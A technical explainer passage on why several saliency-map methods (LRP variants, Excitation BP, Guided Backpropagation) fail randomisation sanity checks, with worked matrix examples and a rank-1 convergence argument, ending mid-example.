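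To check that 200 images were enough, they added 99% bootstrap intervals to the cascade results for VGG-16. A bootstrap draws 200 images from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average score. After many repetitions, the middle 99% of these averages form the interval. The intervals measure how much the result depends on which images were sampled, but not how much it would vary with a different draw of random weights.

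The two tests can give different results. For example, suppose a method displayed the average activation of the last convolutional layer. Its map would change as soon as the cascade reached the convolutional layers, but it would be the same for every class. The method would therefore fail the random-logit test completely, even though it responds to most of the weights. The modified backpropagation methods fail both tests, which suggests that both failures happen because the last layers' contribution is lost on the way back to the pixels.

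DeepLIFT was the exception. Of all the modified backpropagation methods that Sixt and colleagues tested, it was the only one they counted as passing.

### Measured results and arguments

Sixt and colleagues (2020) argue that many well-known methods outside the modified backpropagation family should pass, but they discuss no individual scores for these methods. They call a method "converging" if its backward pass turns different starting relevance into almost the same direction, and they argue that only methods that alter the backward rule can do this. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM leave that rule unchanged, and black-box methods such as Occlusion, LIME and SHAP have no backward pass, so none of them should converge.

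The argument convincingly rules out one cause of failure. For instance, two logits that respond differently to a covered patch must get different Occlusion maps. But a method can fail for other reasons. Integrated Gradients doesn't converge, yet its maps still kept the outline of the junco. Sixt and colleagues also warn that the methods on their list may have other limitations. They left out a few modified backpropagation methods, so a method's absence from their results isn't evidence either way.

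In the table below, "argued" marks a method that should not converge according to this argument.

| Method | Random-logit test | Parameter-randomisation test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Argued | Passes | Sixt and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues |
| Grad-CAM | Argued | Passes, although its SSIM stays high | Sixt and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues |
| SmoothGrad | Argued | Doubtful: rank correlation still 0.75 with a random last layer | Sixt and colleagues; *FedXCrop* |
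| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Argued | Signed scores change, the look of the map remains | Sixt and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues |
| Occlusion, LIME, SHAP | Argued | Argued | Sixt and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | Passes | Passes | Sixt and colleagues |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails | Fails | Sixt and colleagues; Adebayo and colleagues |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No result | Fails, in code with a bug | Adebayo and colleagues |
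| Deconvnet, RectGrad | Fails | Fails | Sixt and colleagues |
| LRP α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation BP | Fails | Fails | Sixt and colleagues |
| PatternAttribution | Fails | Fails, apart from changes of sign | Sixt and colleagues |

### Does Integrated Gradients pass?

Integrated Gradients gives pixel *i* the score

(x_i − x′_i) × (average gradient at pixel *i* along the path)

where x is the image and x′ is the baseline. Only the second factor depends on the network. The first factor, the input multiplier, comes from the photograph and the baseline, so it is exactly the same before and after randomisation. With a black baseline, the multiplier is the photograph itself.

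Take three pixels with brightness 0, 0.1 and 0.9. Suppose their average gradients are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.6 in the trained network and −0.3, 0.5 and −0.4 in the randomised one. The scores are then

trained: 0, −0.04, 0.54

randomised: 0, 0.05, −0.36

Without the signs, both rows rank the pixels in the same order, with the black pixel at zero, the dark one slightly higher and the bright one highest, so the absolute rank correlation is 1. With the signs, one row's order is the exact reverse of the other's. The gradient with the largest absolute value is at the third pixel in one network and the second pixel in the other, so the agreement between the two absolute maps comes from the photograph.

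Adebayo and colleagues checked this idea by multiplying an image by two different random vectors, which stood in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. The structure of the image dominated the products, especially for images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are black and stay at zero whatever the gradient is. The same effect appears in a linear model with random weights, where the gradient map is white noise but the Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the input.

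Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes if one keeps the signs of the attributions. The signed rank correlations reported by Adebayo and colleagues support this. The disagreement is therefore more about what a person sees in the displayed map than about what the method computes.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared Integrated Gradients with its usual multiplier and without it. They randomised the layers of an Inception network from the top down, repeating the randomisation ten times for each layer. From the third layer on, the maps without the multiplier looked random, while the maps with it did not. The SSIM without the multiplier was almost half of the SSIM with it. The signed rank correlation was close to zero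 for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised, as in the 2018 result.

These image results rest on a small sample. Kokhlikyan and colleagues worked mainly with one example and confirmed the pattern on ten, while Sixt and colleagues used 200 images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that their way of drawing random weights made the network less smooth, which made its gradients noisier and the sum along the path less accurate. This noise may explain some of the change in the maps without the multiplier. The gap between the maps with and without the multiplier is still hard to explain by noise alone, because both versions used the same noisy gradients.

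Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect the multiplier to affect gradient times input, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP in the same way as Integrated Gradients. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients over several baselines. When the researchers removed the multiplier from DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, the maps reacted to random weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM have no multiplier but also failed, so they must have a different fault.

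Sixt and colleagues counted DeepLIFT as passing, but Kokhlikyan and colleagues expect its usual form to look much the same after randomisation. The two claims are compatible if the photograph accounts for part of the similarity that remains in the passing group, where SSIM is as high as 0.8. Randomising the late layers changes DeepLIFT's maps far more than those of LRP α1β0, but someone who ignores the signs of the attributions may not see much of the change.

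The same team also tested BERT, a language model that they had trained further to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. Integrated Gradients scores every number, and the researchers added up these scores to get one per token. The median cosine similarity between explanations before and after randomisation was close to zero, with and without the multiplier. According to the team, this is because the lists have no visible structure that could carry over the way a photograph's edges do, and because the positive and negative scores within a list tend to cancel when added.

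Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomisation for text than for images. They weaken this comparison by using different measures, SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which takes account of signs, for text. The median signed rank correlations were near zero for both. The difference is in appearance, since after randomisation an explanation of a sentence looks arbitrary, while an Integrated Gradients map of a photograph still looks like the photograph.

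For images, Integrated Gradients passes with signed scores and largely fails with absolute values. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing the explanation both with and without the multiplier, which shows how much of the map comes from the input alone.

### Vision transformers and other recent tests

The 2020 grouping has held up reasonably well in later tests, but the methods that pass are less alike than the group's name suggests. There is an argument for counting SmoothGrad among them, but its result in *FedXCrop* shows that a method can avoid convergence and still react only weakly to randomisation.

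Some of the newer evidence comes from vision transformers. These networks split an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and combine information across patches using attention layers. The original studies used convolutional and fully connected networks, so their results may not apply to vision transformers.

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a version of the parameter-randomisation test on two vision transformers and several convolutional networks. They gave new random weights to ten randomly selected layers and measured the change in each map as 1 minus the absolute correlation with the original. Using batches of 32 pet photographs, they tested five methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which swaps patches between images and records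 the effect on the network's performance. All five showed moderate to strong changes. Because the score uses the absolute correlation, a map whose values only changed sign would have counted as unchanged.

The size of the change depended on the network as well as the method. Maps from the 201-layer DenseNet changed more than maps from the 121-layer version for every method. ResNet-101 maps changed more than ResNet-18 maps for every method except Grad-CAM, even though ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 and only about a tenth of ResNet-101. For the two transformers, maps from the smaller one mostly changed more, although Integrated Gradients hardly differed between them. Pretraining on a large image collection also tended to make the maps depend more on the weights. A method's score on this test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which network was used.

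Cedro and Chlebus tested no modified backpropagation methods, so their results support the old grouping only for the methods that pass. Their results also don't bear on the random-logit test, because each of their networks distinguished only two classes, such as diseased and healthy lungs, which left no unrelated classes to draw from.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests backward methods on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, as well as on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and includes cascading randomisation. On the transformer, the maps from LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 changed least after complete randomisation, with a rank correlation of magnitudes of 0.454 and a HOG score of 0.469. Two unrelated maps would score about zero on both. This agrees with the 2020 study, which found that this variant of LRP converges too.

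The figure is far below the near-perfect scores that Sixt and colleagues reported in 2020, but the two are hard to compare. Sixt and colleagues used SSIM, and their most striking results came before the early layers were randomised. Complete randomisation changes those layers too, which usually alters the saliency map even if the method ignores the end of the network.

On VGG-16, the same paper reports a rank correlation of 0.341 and a HOG score of 0.457 for LRP-ε, the basic LRP rule with a small constant that prevents division by near-zero numbers. According to Adebayo and colleagues, LRP-ε approximates gradient times input, and Sixt and colleagues found that the basic rule does not converge. So a method from the passing group can also keep a fair amount of its map after all the network's weights are randomised. The most likely reason is the input multiplier. It may also have raised the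 score on the transformer, since LRP splits relevance in the first layer according to the pixel values times the weights.

Object detectors locate several objects in one image, and a user will want a separate explanation for each, so detectors are a natural place to look for class insensitivity. There is less evidence for them, however. Sixt and colleagues cite a 2019 study of one such detector, in which Tsunakawa and colleagues noted that modified backpropagation was insensitive to class and proposed a contrastive rule to fix this.

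*Playing the Network Backward* also examines whether a stable map means that the calculation behind it was stable. The paper models relevance as travelling along random paths from the output to the pixels, and uses the Hellinger distance to measure how much the probabilities of these paths differ between the trained and the randomised network. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two networks have no path in common. In the cascade, it rose with the first random layer and levelled off near the value for a fully random network, even where the maps still looked alike. Across images, the distance barely correlated with the similarity of the maps, with rank correlations of at most 0.19 in absolute value.

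This is a limited defence of the failing methods. A backward rule that uses every layer's weights will almost inevitably send relevance along different paths when those weights change. The map shows only the sum over the many paths that end at each pixel, so a user who has only the map can't recover the difference in paths. The paper accepts that the methods still fail at the level of the map.

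## Why do positive-only rules give every class the same map?

LRP α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation BP fail both tests because they send relevance backward only along positive contributions. Each layer that applies this rule makes the relevance from different starting points more similar. In a deep network, the relevance that reaches the pixels forms almost the same pattern whether it started at the logit for "cat" or "teapot".

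### The z+ rule

Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, called the shared rule the z+ rule. For a neuron *i* and the neurons *j* that it feeds in the next layer, it reads

R_i = Σ_j ( h_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_k h_k w_kj⁺ ) R_j

Here R_j is the relevance neuron *j* has already received, h_i is the activation of neuron *i*, and w_ij⁺ is the weight from *i* to *j*, or zero if that weight is negative. The fraction is *i*'s share of all the positive input to *j*. It can't be negative, because activations after a ReLU never are. The shares of all the neurons that feed *j* add up to 1.

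Suppose three neurons with activations 1, 2 and 4 feed a neuron above them through weights of 3, 1 and −1. Their contributions are 3, 2 and −4. The positive ones sum to 5, so the first neuron gets 60% of the relevance and the second gets 40%. The third gets none, although it reduced the upper neuron's input from 5 to 1.

Researchers arrived at this rule in several ways. Bach and colleagues had already proposed it as LRP α1β0 when Montavon and colleagues derived it from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function from its value and slope at a chosen point. They treat a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and look for a "root point", a nearby set of inputs for which that relevance is zero. Each input's score is the slope times its distance from the root point. If the inputs come from a ReLU layer, they search along the line from the actual inputs to a point where every input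 with a positive weight is zero. Only inputs with positive weights change along this line, so only they can get a score.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) starts from probability instead. A walker begins at an output neuron and steps down through the network one layer at a time. At each neuron, it chooses among the inputs with positive weights, with probability proportional to the input's activation times its weight. These probabilities are the fractions in the formula above, and a neuron's relevance is the probability that the walker visits it.

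Other rules come close to z+. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) presents LRP α1β0 as a Taylor decomposition applied layer by layer, which makes it nearly the same method as Deep Taylor Decomposition. A newer version of LRP has a setting, γ, that favours positive weights. According to *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022), it becomes the z+ rule as γ goes to infinity.

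The rule meets two requirements that Montavon and colleagues set for a heatmap: the scores add up to the output being explained, and none of them is negative. They acknowledged that ruling out negative scores means assuming that the image contains no evidence against the class. But they did not foresee the effect of applying this restriction at many layers in a row.

### A chain of non-negative matrices

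To see what happens over many layers, collect the shares for one layer in a matrix Z_l⁺, with a column for each upper neuron and a row for each lower one. A backward step is then a multiplication by this matrix, and the whole backward pass is

r_0 = Z_1⁺ Z_2⁺ … Z_n⁺ r_n

where r_0 is the map. The starting vector r_n is zero everywhere except at the class under explanation, where it holds the value of the logit. No matrix in this chain has a negative entry. Zhang and colleagues wrote out the same product in 2016, as the transition matrices of a Markov chain, a random process in which the next step depends only on the present position.

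The random-logit test changes only r_n in the product, because the network and the image stay the same. When the parameter-randomisation test replaces the last layer's weights, only Z_n⁺ and the value of the logit change. The other matrices stay the same, since each depends on its own layer's weights and on activations from the layers below. Both tests therefore check whether a difference at the top of the chain remains after multiplication by all the matrices below it.

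Gu and colleagues attributed the problem to the z+ rule's lack of a ReLU mask, the step in the ordinary gradient that sets the backward signal to zero wherever a ReLU was off. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the formula supports them. A neuron that is off has an activation of zero, so its share of the relevance is already zero and a mask would change nothing.

### Two classes end up in one direction

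A network with two neurons per layer is enough to show the effect. We can add a second upper neuron to the earlier example, with weights of 3, 3.5 and −1 from the three lower neurons. The contributions to it are 3, 7 and −4, so its shares are 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The third lower neuron receives no share from either upper neuron, so we can drop it. The remaining shares form this matrix.

| | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
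|---|---|---|
| To lower neuron 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| To lower neuron 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Now suppose that every layer has this same matrix, and that the two starting vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand for two classes. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. After one layer, the vectors are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7), and their cosine similarity is

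(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) / (0.721 × 0.762) ≈ 0.84

Further layers bring them together quickly.

| Layers passed | Relevance from class 1 | Relevance from class 2 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.84 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.98 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.9986 |
| 4 | (0.433, 0.567) | (0.425, 0.575) | 0.9999 |

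Each layer shrinks the difference between the two vectors to 30% of its previous size. In the first entry, the difference goes from 1 to 0.3, 0.09, 0.027 and 0.0081, and after 16 layers only about 0.000000004 would be left. Both vectors approach (3/7, 4/7), or about (0.429, 0.571).

The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix whose two columns are both (3/7, 4/7). This is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector *c*. We can write such a matrix as C = cγᵀ, where γ lists the multiples, and multiplying it by any vector *v* gives

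C v = (γᵀv) c

The term in brackets is a number, so the result is always a multiple of *c*, and *v* can affect only its length and sign. In the example both multiples are 1, so a starting vector (a, b) becomes (a + b) times (3/7, 4/7). Starting from (2, −5) gives −3 times (3/7, 4/7), the same pattern with its sign reversed.

### The rank-1 theorem

Sixt and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for a wide class of non-negative matrices, the product of an infinite sequence converges to a rank-1 matrix. The theorem applies when no matrix in the sequence has a zero column and the entries converge to a limit matrix with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns (columns at right angles). The matrices may differ in size, as layers do, provided that the sizes don't grow without bound.

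Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no positive entry in the same row. In a network, this means that two upper neurons send their relevance to separate sets of lower neurons. The identity matrix, for example, passes each neuron's relevance to a single neuron below, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) never get closer. If the matrices converge to a limit with no orthogonal columns, the mixing does not fade as the chain gets longer. *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (2019) uses a term from Markov chain theory, "scrambling", for a matrix in which no two rows are orthogonal, which is the same condition with rows and columns exchanged.

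The proof tracks s_n, the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns of M_n, the product of the first *n* matrices. Multiplying M_n by the next matrix produces new columns, each a weighted sum of the old ones with no negative weights. Such a sum always lies inside the cone spanned by the old columns, so the new columns span a cone that is no wider. In the two-neuron example, the angle goes from 90 degrees to 33, 10, 3 and finally 0.9.

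It follows that s_n never decreases. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, s_n must settle at some value, and the rest of the proof shows that this value is 1. Suppose it were lower. If some pair of columns is closer together than the widest pair, blending in the closer pair pulls the new columns together. If all pairs are equally far apart, the cosine still rises, because a sum of arrows that point in different directions is shorter than the sum of their lengths. In both cases, s_n would keep growing by a factor that stays above 1 by a fixed amount, so it would eventually exceed 1, which is impossible. The argument fails only if the columns of the limit don't blend, and the theorem's conditions exclude those cases.

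The result for square matrices long predates saliency maps. *Contractive inhomogeneous products of non-negative matrices* (1979) credits Hajnal with showing that such products approach rank 1 under broad conditions, and adds that the distance between two directions shrinks at least exponentially. Sixt and colleagues point out that one can extend the square case to layers of different sizes by multiplying neighbouring matrices until the product is square. They also give their own proof, shown above, because it needs nothing more advanced than angles.

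Bengio and Frasconi had described the same effect in *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*, which studied models that step through a sequence of hidden states with fixed or changing probabilities. They found that the state at a late step becomes almost independent of the starting state, and that the credit sent backwards through the steps, which the model needs for learning, also becomes diffuse. In one demonstration, they multiplied random transition matrices together, and the rows of the product were already becoming equal after four factors. Similarly, after enough steps, the position of Excitation BP's walker depends very little on the output neuron where it began.

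Zhang and colleagues saw a symptom of this in 2016 when they used GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, to make Excitation BP maps of a photograph of an elephant and a zebra. The map for "elephant" still highlighted the zebra. They subtracted one map from another to make the result more specific to the class, but did not trace the problem to the repeated multiplication.

### Do the layers of a real network meet the conditions?

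According to Sixt and colleagues, fully connected layers do. Orthogonal columns are unlikely there because any two upper neurons will almost certainly share a positive contribution from the layer below. Suppose that 100 neurons in the lower layer are active, and that each weight is independently positive or negative with equal probability. Each active neuron then has a one-in-four chance of contributing positively to both upper neurons. The chance that none of the 100 contributes positively to both is 0.75 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

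A column can be zero if a neuron gets no positive input. Without a positive bias, such a neuron has an activation of zero and gets no relevance from above, so we can delete it from the chain without changing the map.

A 1 × 1 convolution handles each location of its grid separately, so relevance doesn't mix between locations. Because the columns for different locations are orthogonal, the theorem doesn't apply to the grid as a whole. It does apply within each location, where the relevance is spread over many channels, one for each feature the layer detects. The pattern across the channels converges, but each location keeps its own overall strength. Sixt and colleagues call this local convergence. If convergence were only local, changing the class could still brighten one part of the map and dim another.

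Larger filters overlap, so relevance spreads sideways as it moves down. The 1979 paper has a condition that suits this case better than Theorem 1, because it does not require every matrix to mix everything, only that any product of some fixed number of the matrices has only positive entries. The last group of convolutional layers in ResNet-50 works on a 7 × 7 grid. A 3 × 3 filter moves relevance by up to one position, so relevance at the centre can reach the whole grid after three such filters, and relevance in a corner can reach the opposite corner after six. Sixt and colleagues found considerable global convergence in this network, though they expect convolutions to converge globally more slowly than fully connected layers. In VGG-16, relevance passes through three fully connected layers before it reaches any convolutional ones, so much of the difference between two classes may already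 be gone.

A bigger gap is that the theorem is about infinitely many matrices, while VGG-16 has 16 weight layers. A product of matrices can converge in the limit but hardly converge at all after 16 steps. For example, a matrix with rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99), in which each neuron passes nearly all its relevance to one neuron below, meets all the conditions of the theorem. Yet after 16 such layers, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become about (0.86, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.86), with a cosine similarity of only 0.31. Bengio and Frasconi likewise found that the start of a sequence is easier to remember when the transition probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Whether a real network's map still depends on the class therefore depends on how fast the product of its matrices converges.

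### Negative entries slow convergence but don't prevent it

Theorem 1 requires non-negative matrices. Negative entries can preserve the difference between classes in a backward pass, but they don't guarantee it. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is a rotation. It turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and then into (−0.28, 0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28). The two vectors stay at right angles through any number of layers, so the difference between the classes is preserved down to the bottom of the network.

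But with the matrix whose rows are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), the cosine similarity of the two vectors is −0.8 after one layer and −0.9997 after four. By then, the vectors lie almost on the same line but point in opposite directions. In a saliency map, both classes would show the same pattern with opposite signs.

The general case depends on the matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. A rank-1 matrix has only one singular value above zero, so a product is nearly rank-1 if its largest singular value is far greater than the second largest. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) compares two kinds of linear network. If all the weight matrices are orthogonal, as rotations are, every singular value of the product is 1 at any depth. If the weights are random numbers from a normal distribution, the stretching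 becomes very uneven. In a wide network with *L* layers, the largest squared singular value is

(L + 1)^(L + 1) / L^L

which is about 45 for 16 layers, while the average stays at 1. Some directions gain a lot on others, although this is a long way from a collapse onto a single direction.

A product of random mixed-sign matrices does approach rank 1 if it has enough layers. *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) notes that the gap between the two largest singular values grows exponentially with the number of matrices. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to products with ReLU-like gates between the matrices, which switch some neurons off, and describes how the singular values separate at realistic depths. Sixt and colleagues state without qualification that the gradient does not converge to a rank-1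 matrix, but these results make it safer to read that as a claim about networks of ordinary depth.

The columns of a non-negative matrix tend to point in similar directions. Two long columns of random numbers from a normal distribution are nearly at right angles, because their positive and negative products cancel in the dot product. If we set the negative numbers to zero, no products cancel, and the cosine similarity of the two columns rises to about 0.32. If we take absolute values instead, it rises to about 0.64. So the cone in Sixt and colleagues' proof is fairly narrow before the first multiplication.

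### How fast non-negative chains collapse

Sixt and colleagues simulated this with chains of random matrices whose sizes matched the layers of VGG-16, starting from the last layer. They treated each convolution as 1 × 1, so a layer with 256 channels on one side and 128 on the other became a 256 × 128 matrix. As they added matrices to each chain, they recorded the median cosine similarity between the columns of the product.

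A simulation compared chains of several kinds of random matrix. One kind had entries drawn from a normal distribution. Another had the same entries with the negative ones set to zero, which left about half of them at zero, and a third used absolute values. In the non-negative chains, the cosine similarity between columns converged exponentially to 1, and after 7 multiplications the columns pointed in the same direction to within rounding error. The zeros slowed this convergence only a little.

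Sixt and colleagues also tried matrices with some negative weight, multiplying the positive entries by α and the negative ones by β before adding them together. Chains of these matrices still converged as long as β was below 4, so the researchers included LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 in their tests on real networks, as a variant that might just avoid convergence.

The simulation makes rapid collapse plausible for a network with 16 layers, but most of its matrices were random. A trained network might send relevance along much more selective routes, like the slow matrix in the example above. The simulation also treats every convolution as 1 × 1, so it ignores how relevance spreads across the image. Settling the question requires measuring convergence in trained networks.

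### Cosine similarity convergence

Sixt and colleagues' measure is cosine similarity convergence (CSC). It leaves the network's weights alone and randomises the relevance instead.

1. Pass an image through the trained network as usual and keep all the activations.
2. Choose a starting layer, such as the last one.
3. Replace the relevance at that layer with a vector of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Do the same with a second, independent vector.
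4. Send both vectors down through the network with the attribution method's own backward rule.
5. At every layer on the way, compute the cosine similarity of the two relevance vectors.
6. Repeat for other images and random vectors, and take the median at each layer.

They used 200 images with five random vectors each, giving 1,000 paths through the network. At a convolutional layer, they computed the cosine similarity between the two vectors across the channels, separately for each location.

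If the two vectors become parallel, the layers below the starting point have erased the difference between them. This comparison is more general than either of the two tests, because a new class, new weights in the last layer or any other change above the starting layer can affect the map only through the relevance that reaches that layer. If even random relevance vectors end up in the same direction, none of these changes can alter the map's pattern.

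A more direct method would be to multiply the matrices together and compare the two largest singular values of the product. Sixt and colleagues judged that the product would be too large, so they used CSC, which needs only ordinary backward passes. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a matrix connecting them to a layer of 4,096 neurons in VGG-16 would have more than 600 million entries, and every image would need its own matrix.

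Sixt and colleagues write that the cosine similarity is 1 after perfect convergence, but it can also be −1, because a rank-1 matrix may give its two outputs opposite signs. Under a linear rule such as z+, reversing the sign of a starting vector reverses every sign in the layers below, so positive and negative similarities would be equally common and their median would be close to 0. The published medians near 1 make sense only if Sixt and colleagues ignored the sign. This is reasonable, since two maps that are exact negatives still share the same pattern.

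### Results on trained networks

On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all the modified backpropagation methods in the study except DeepLIFT and LRP-z reached a CSC of at least 0.99. LRP-z is the basic LRP rule, which Sixt and colleagues count as a gradient method because it is closely related to gradient times input. A cosine similarity of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, while two random vectors with several hundred entries are usually within a few degrees of a right angle.

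LRP α1β0 was among the fastest to converge. Even on the small CIFAR-10 network, which has four convolutional and two fully connected layers, its median CSC was greater than 1 − 10⁻⁶, an angle of less than a tenth of a degree. The theorem's result for an infinite chain therefore describes the z+ rule well even in a very shallow network.

The LRP variants with some negative weight gave mixed results, in line with the simulation. With the common setting of α = 2 and β = 1, the method converged even though the backward matrices can contain negative entries. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. This setting also produced noisier maps, which lose some of the clean appearance that makes positive-only rules attractive.

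The last step of a CSC curve, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, is less informative than the others. A pixel has only three colour channels, and two random directions in three dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.5, so some of the jump that Sixt and colleagues saw at the input is due to chance. The value at the first convolutional layer, where they also plotted the full distribution, is therefore better to quote.

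CSC also can't distinguish local from global convergence in a convolutional layer, because it compares the vectors one location at a time. It would be 1 everywhere even if a change of class made the left half of the map brighter and the right half darker. Ruling this out for the z+ rule also requires comparing whole maps, as SSIM does. These methods had near-perfect SSIM scores in both tests, and such changes in brightness would have lowered them.

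Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, ran an experiment for a different purpose that supports the same conclusion. Using the z+ rule and two other methods in a trained VGG-16, they started the backward pass from either the strongest 10% of a layer's activations or the weakest 10% that were not zero. The two sets gave clearly different results from layers near the input, but from the higher layers the difference disappeared and both gave the usual map. The two sets share no neurons, so a rule that preserved information about the starting point should have given different maps.

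### What is left for the class to change

If the chain has converged to a rank-1 matrix, the map for class *k* is a fixed pattern *c* multiplied by the logit of class *k*, because the z+ rule's shares add up to 1 for every neuron and so preserve the total relevance. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" then differ only by a factor, which scaling for display removes. This is why the two maps in Sixt and colleagues' example were nearly identical.

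The same formula explains why randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map from LRP α1β0 or Deep Taylor Decomposition. Random weights can make the logit negative. Because the shares are never negative, a negative logit makes every score in the map negative without changing the pattern.

Layers near the input affect the map more than layers near the output. With five layers that all use the matrix from the worked example, a start at (1, 0) gives a final vector of (0.430, 0.570). Replacing the layer nearest the output with a matrix whose rows are (0.9, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.3) barely changes the result, to (0.432, 0.568). Replacing the layer nearest the input instead changes it to (0.787, 0.213). In a top-down cascade, the map can therefore stay nearly constant while one layer after another becomes random, and change only when randomisation gets close to the pixels.

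Different images still get different patterns *c*, because every matrix in the chain contains the image's activations. The theorem doesn't specify what *c* looks like, but Zheng and colleagues show that in a random network with a single wide hidden layer, rules of this kind give a map that approximates the input itself. The active neurons have weight vectors that point to the same side as the input, and a sum of many such vectors without negative terms points roughly towards it. The match was weaker in the trained VGG-16, where the maps kept the edges of the bird but lost background details such as leaves and branches.

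Zheng and colleagues also dispute the rank-1 account. They read it as implying that the map should survive any change to the top layers' weights. But when they removed most of those weights instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. In a fully connected layer they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs, and in each convolutional filter they kept only the first row and column.

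Their experiment shows that the top layers can matter, which doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem requires neurons in one layer to share inputs from the layer below, and removing nearly all the connections undermines this condition. With so few connections left, relevance may enter the convolutional layers at only a few places, and the trimmed filters then spread it less widely. Ordinary random weights leave the connections dense, so relevance still mixes and the map stays the same.

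## Why do Guided Backpropagation and PatternAttribution fail too?

Guided Backpropagation, Deconvnet and RectGrad use the network's own weights in the backward pass, including the negative ones, so the theorem about non-negative matrices doesn't apply to them. They fail because they discard negative signals during that pass, and the remaining signals add up to something close to the input image, whichever class the map is for. PatternNet and PatternAttribution instead fail because they rely on directions estimated from data, which tend to be similar for all the neurons in a layer.

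### A ReLU on the backward signal

Let *r* be the signal that reaches a ReLU from above, and *h* its activation in the forward pass. The methods differ in when they let *r* through.

| Method | Lets *r* through if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | h > 0 |
| Deconvnet | r > 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation | h > 0 and r > 0 |
| RectGrad | h × r > τ |

Otherwise the signal becomes zero. After this step, all four methods multiply by the transposed weights, so the full rule for Guided Backpropagation is

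r_(l−1) = W_lᵀ [M_l r_l]⁺

where M_l is the forward mask, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that was on and a 0 for each that was off. Deconvnet leaves out M_l. The plain gradient leaves out the ReLU, [ ]⁺.

Kim, Seo and colleagues introduced RectGrad in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019). They suspected that gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLUs. To test this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images after replacing the upper left corner of each with random pixels. The corner carried no information about the class, but the gradient maps still gave it non-zero scores. To reduce this noise, RectGrad blocks every neuron whose product of activation and signal falls below a threshold τ. The threshold is a percentile of these products, computed separately for each layer, so at the 98th percentile only the top 2% of neurons pass anything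 on. RectGrad then multiplies the final result by the pixel values and sets negative scores to zero.

With τ = 0, RectGrad is the same as Guided Backpropagation times the input, apart from that final cut at zero. Kim and colleagues found that the maps hardly changed between the 20th and the 80th percentile. They think this is because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero. Above the 80th percentile the maps became sparser, and above the 95th the maps of a cabbage butterfly narrowed to the spots on its wings.

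The final multiplication by the input also introduces a bias. ImageNet pixel values are usually centred on zero, so a pixel of medium brightness gets a score near zero however the network uses it. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) proposes leaving this step out.

### Opposite signals no longer give opposite maps

A small example shows what the extra ReLU does. Suppose an image has two pixels and a layer has eight neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions. The input points at 0°, so the four neurons within 90° of it are on. Suppose also that the signals these neurons receive from the "teapot" logit are exactly the reverse of those from the "cat" logit.

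| Direction of the neuron's weights | 67.5° | 22.5° | −22.5° | −67.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal from "cat" | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Signal from "teapot" | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

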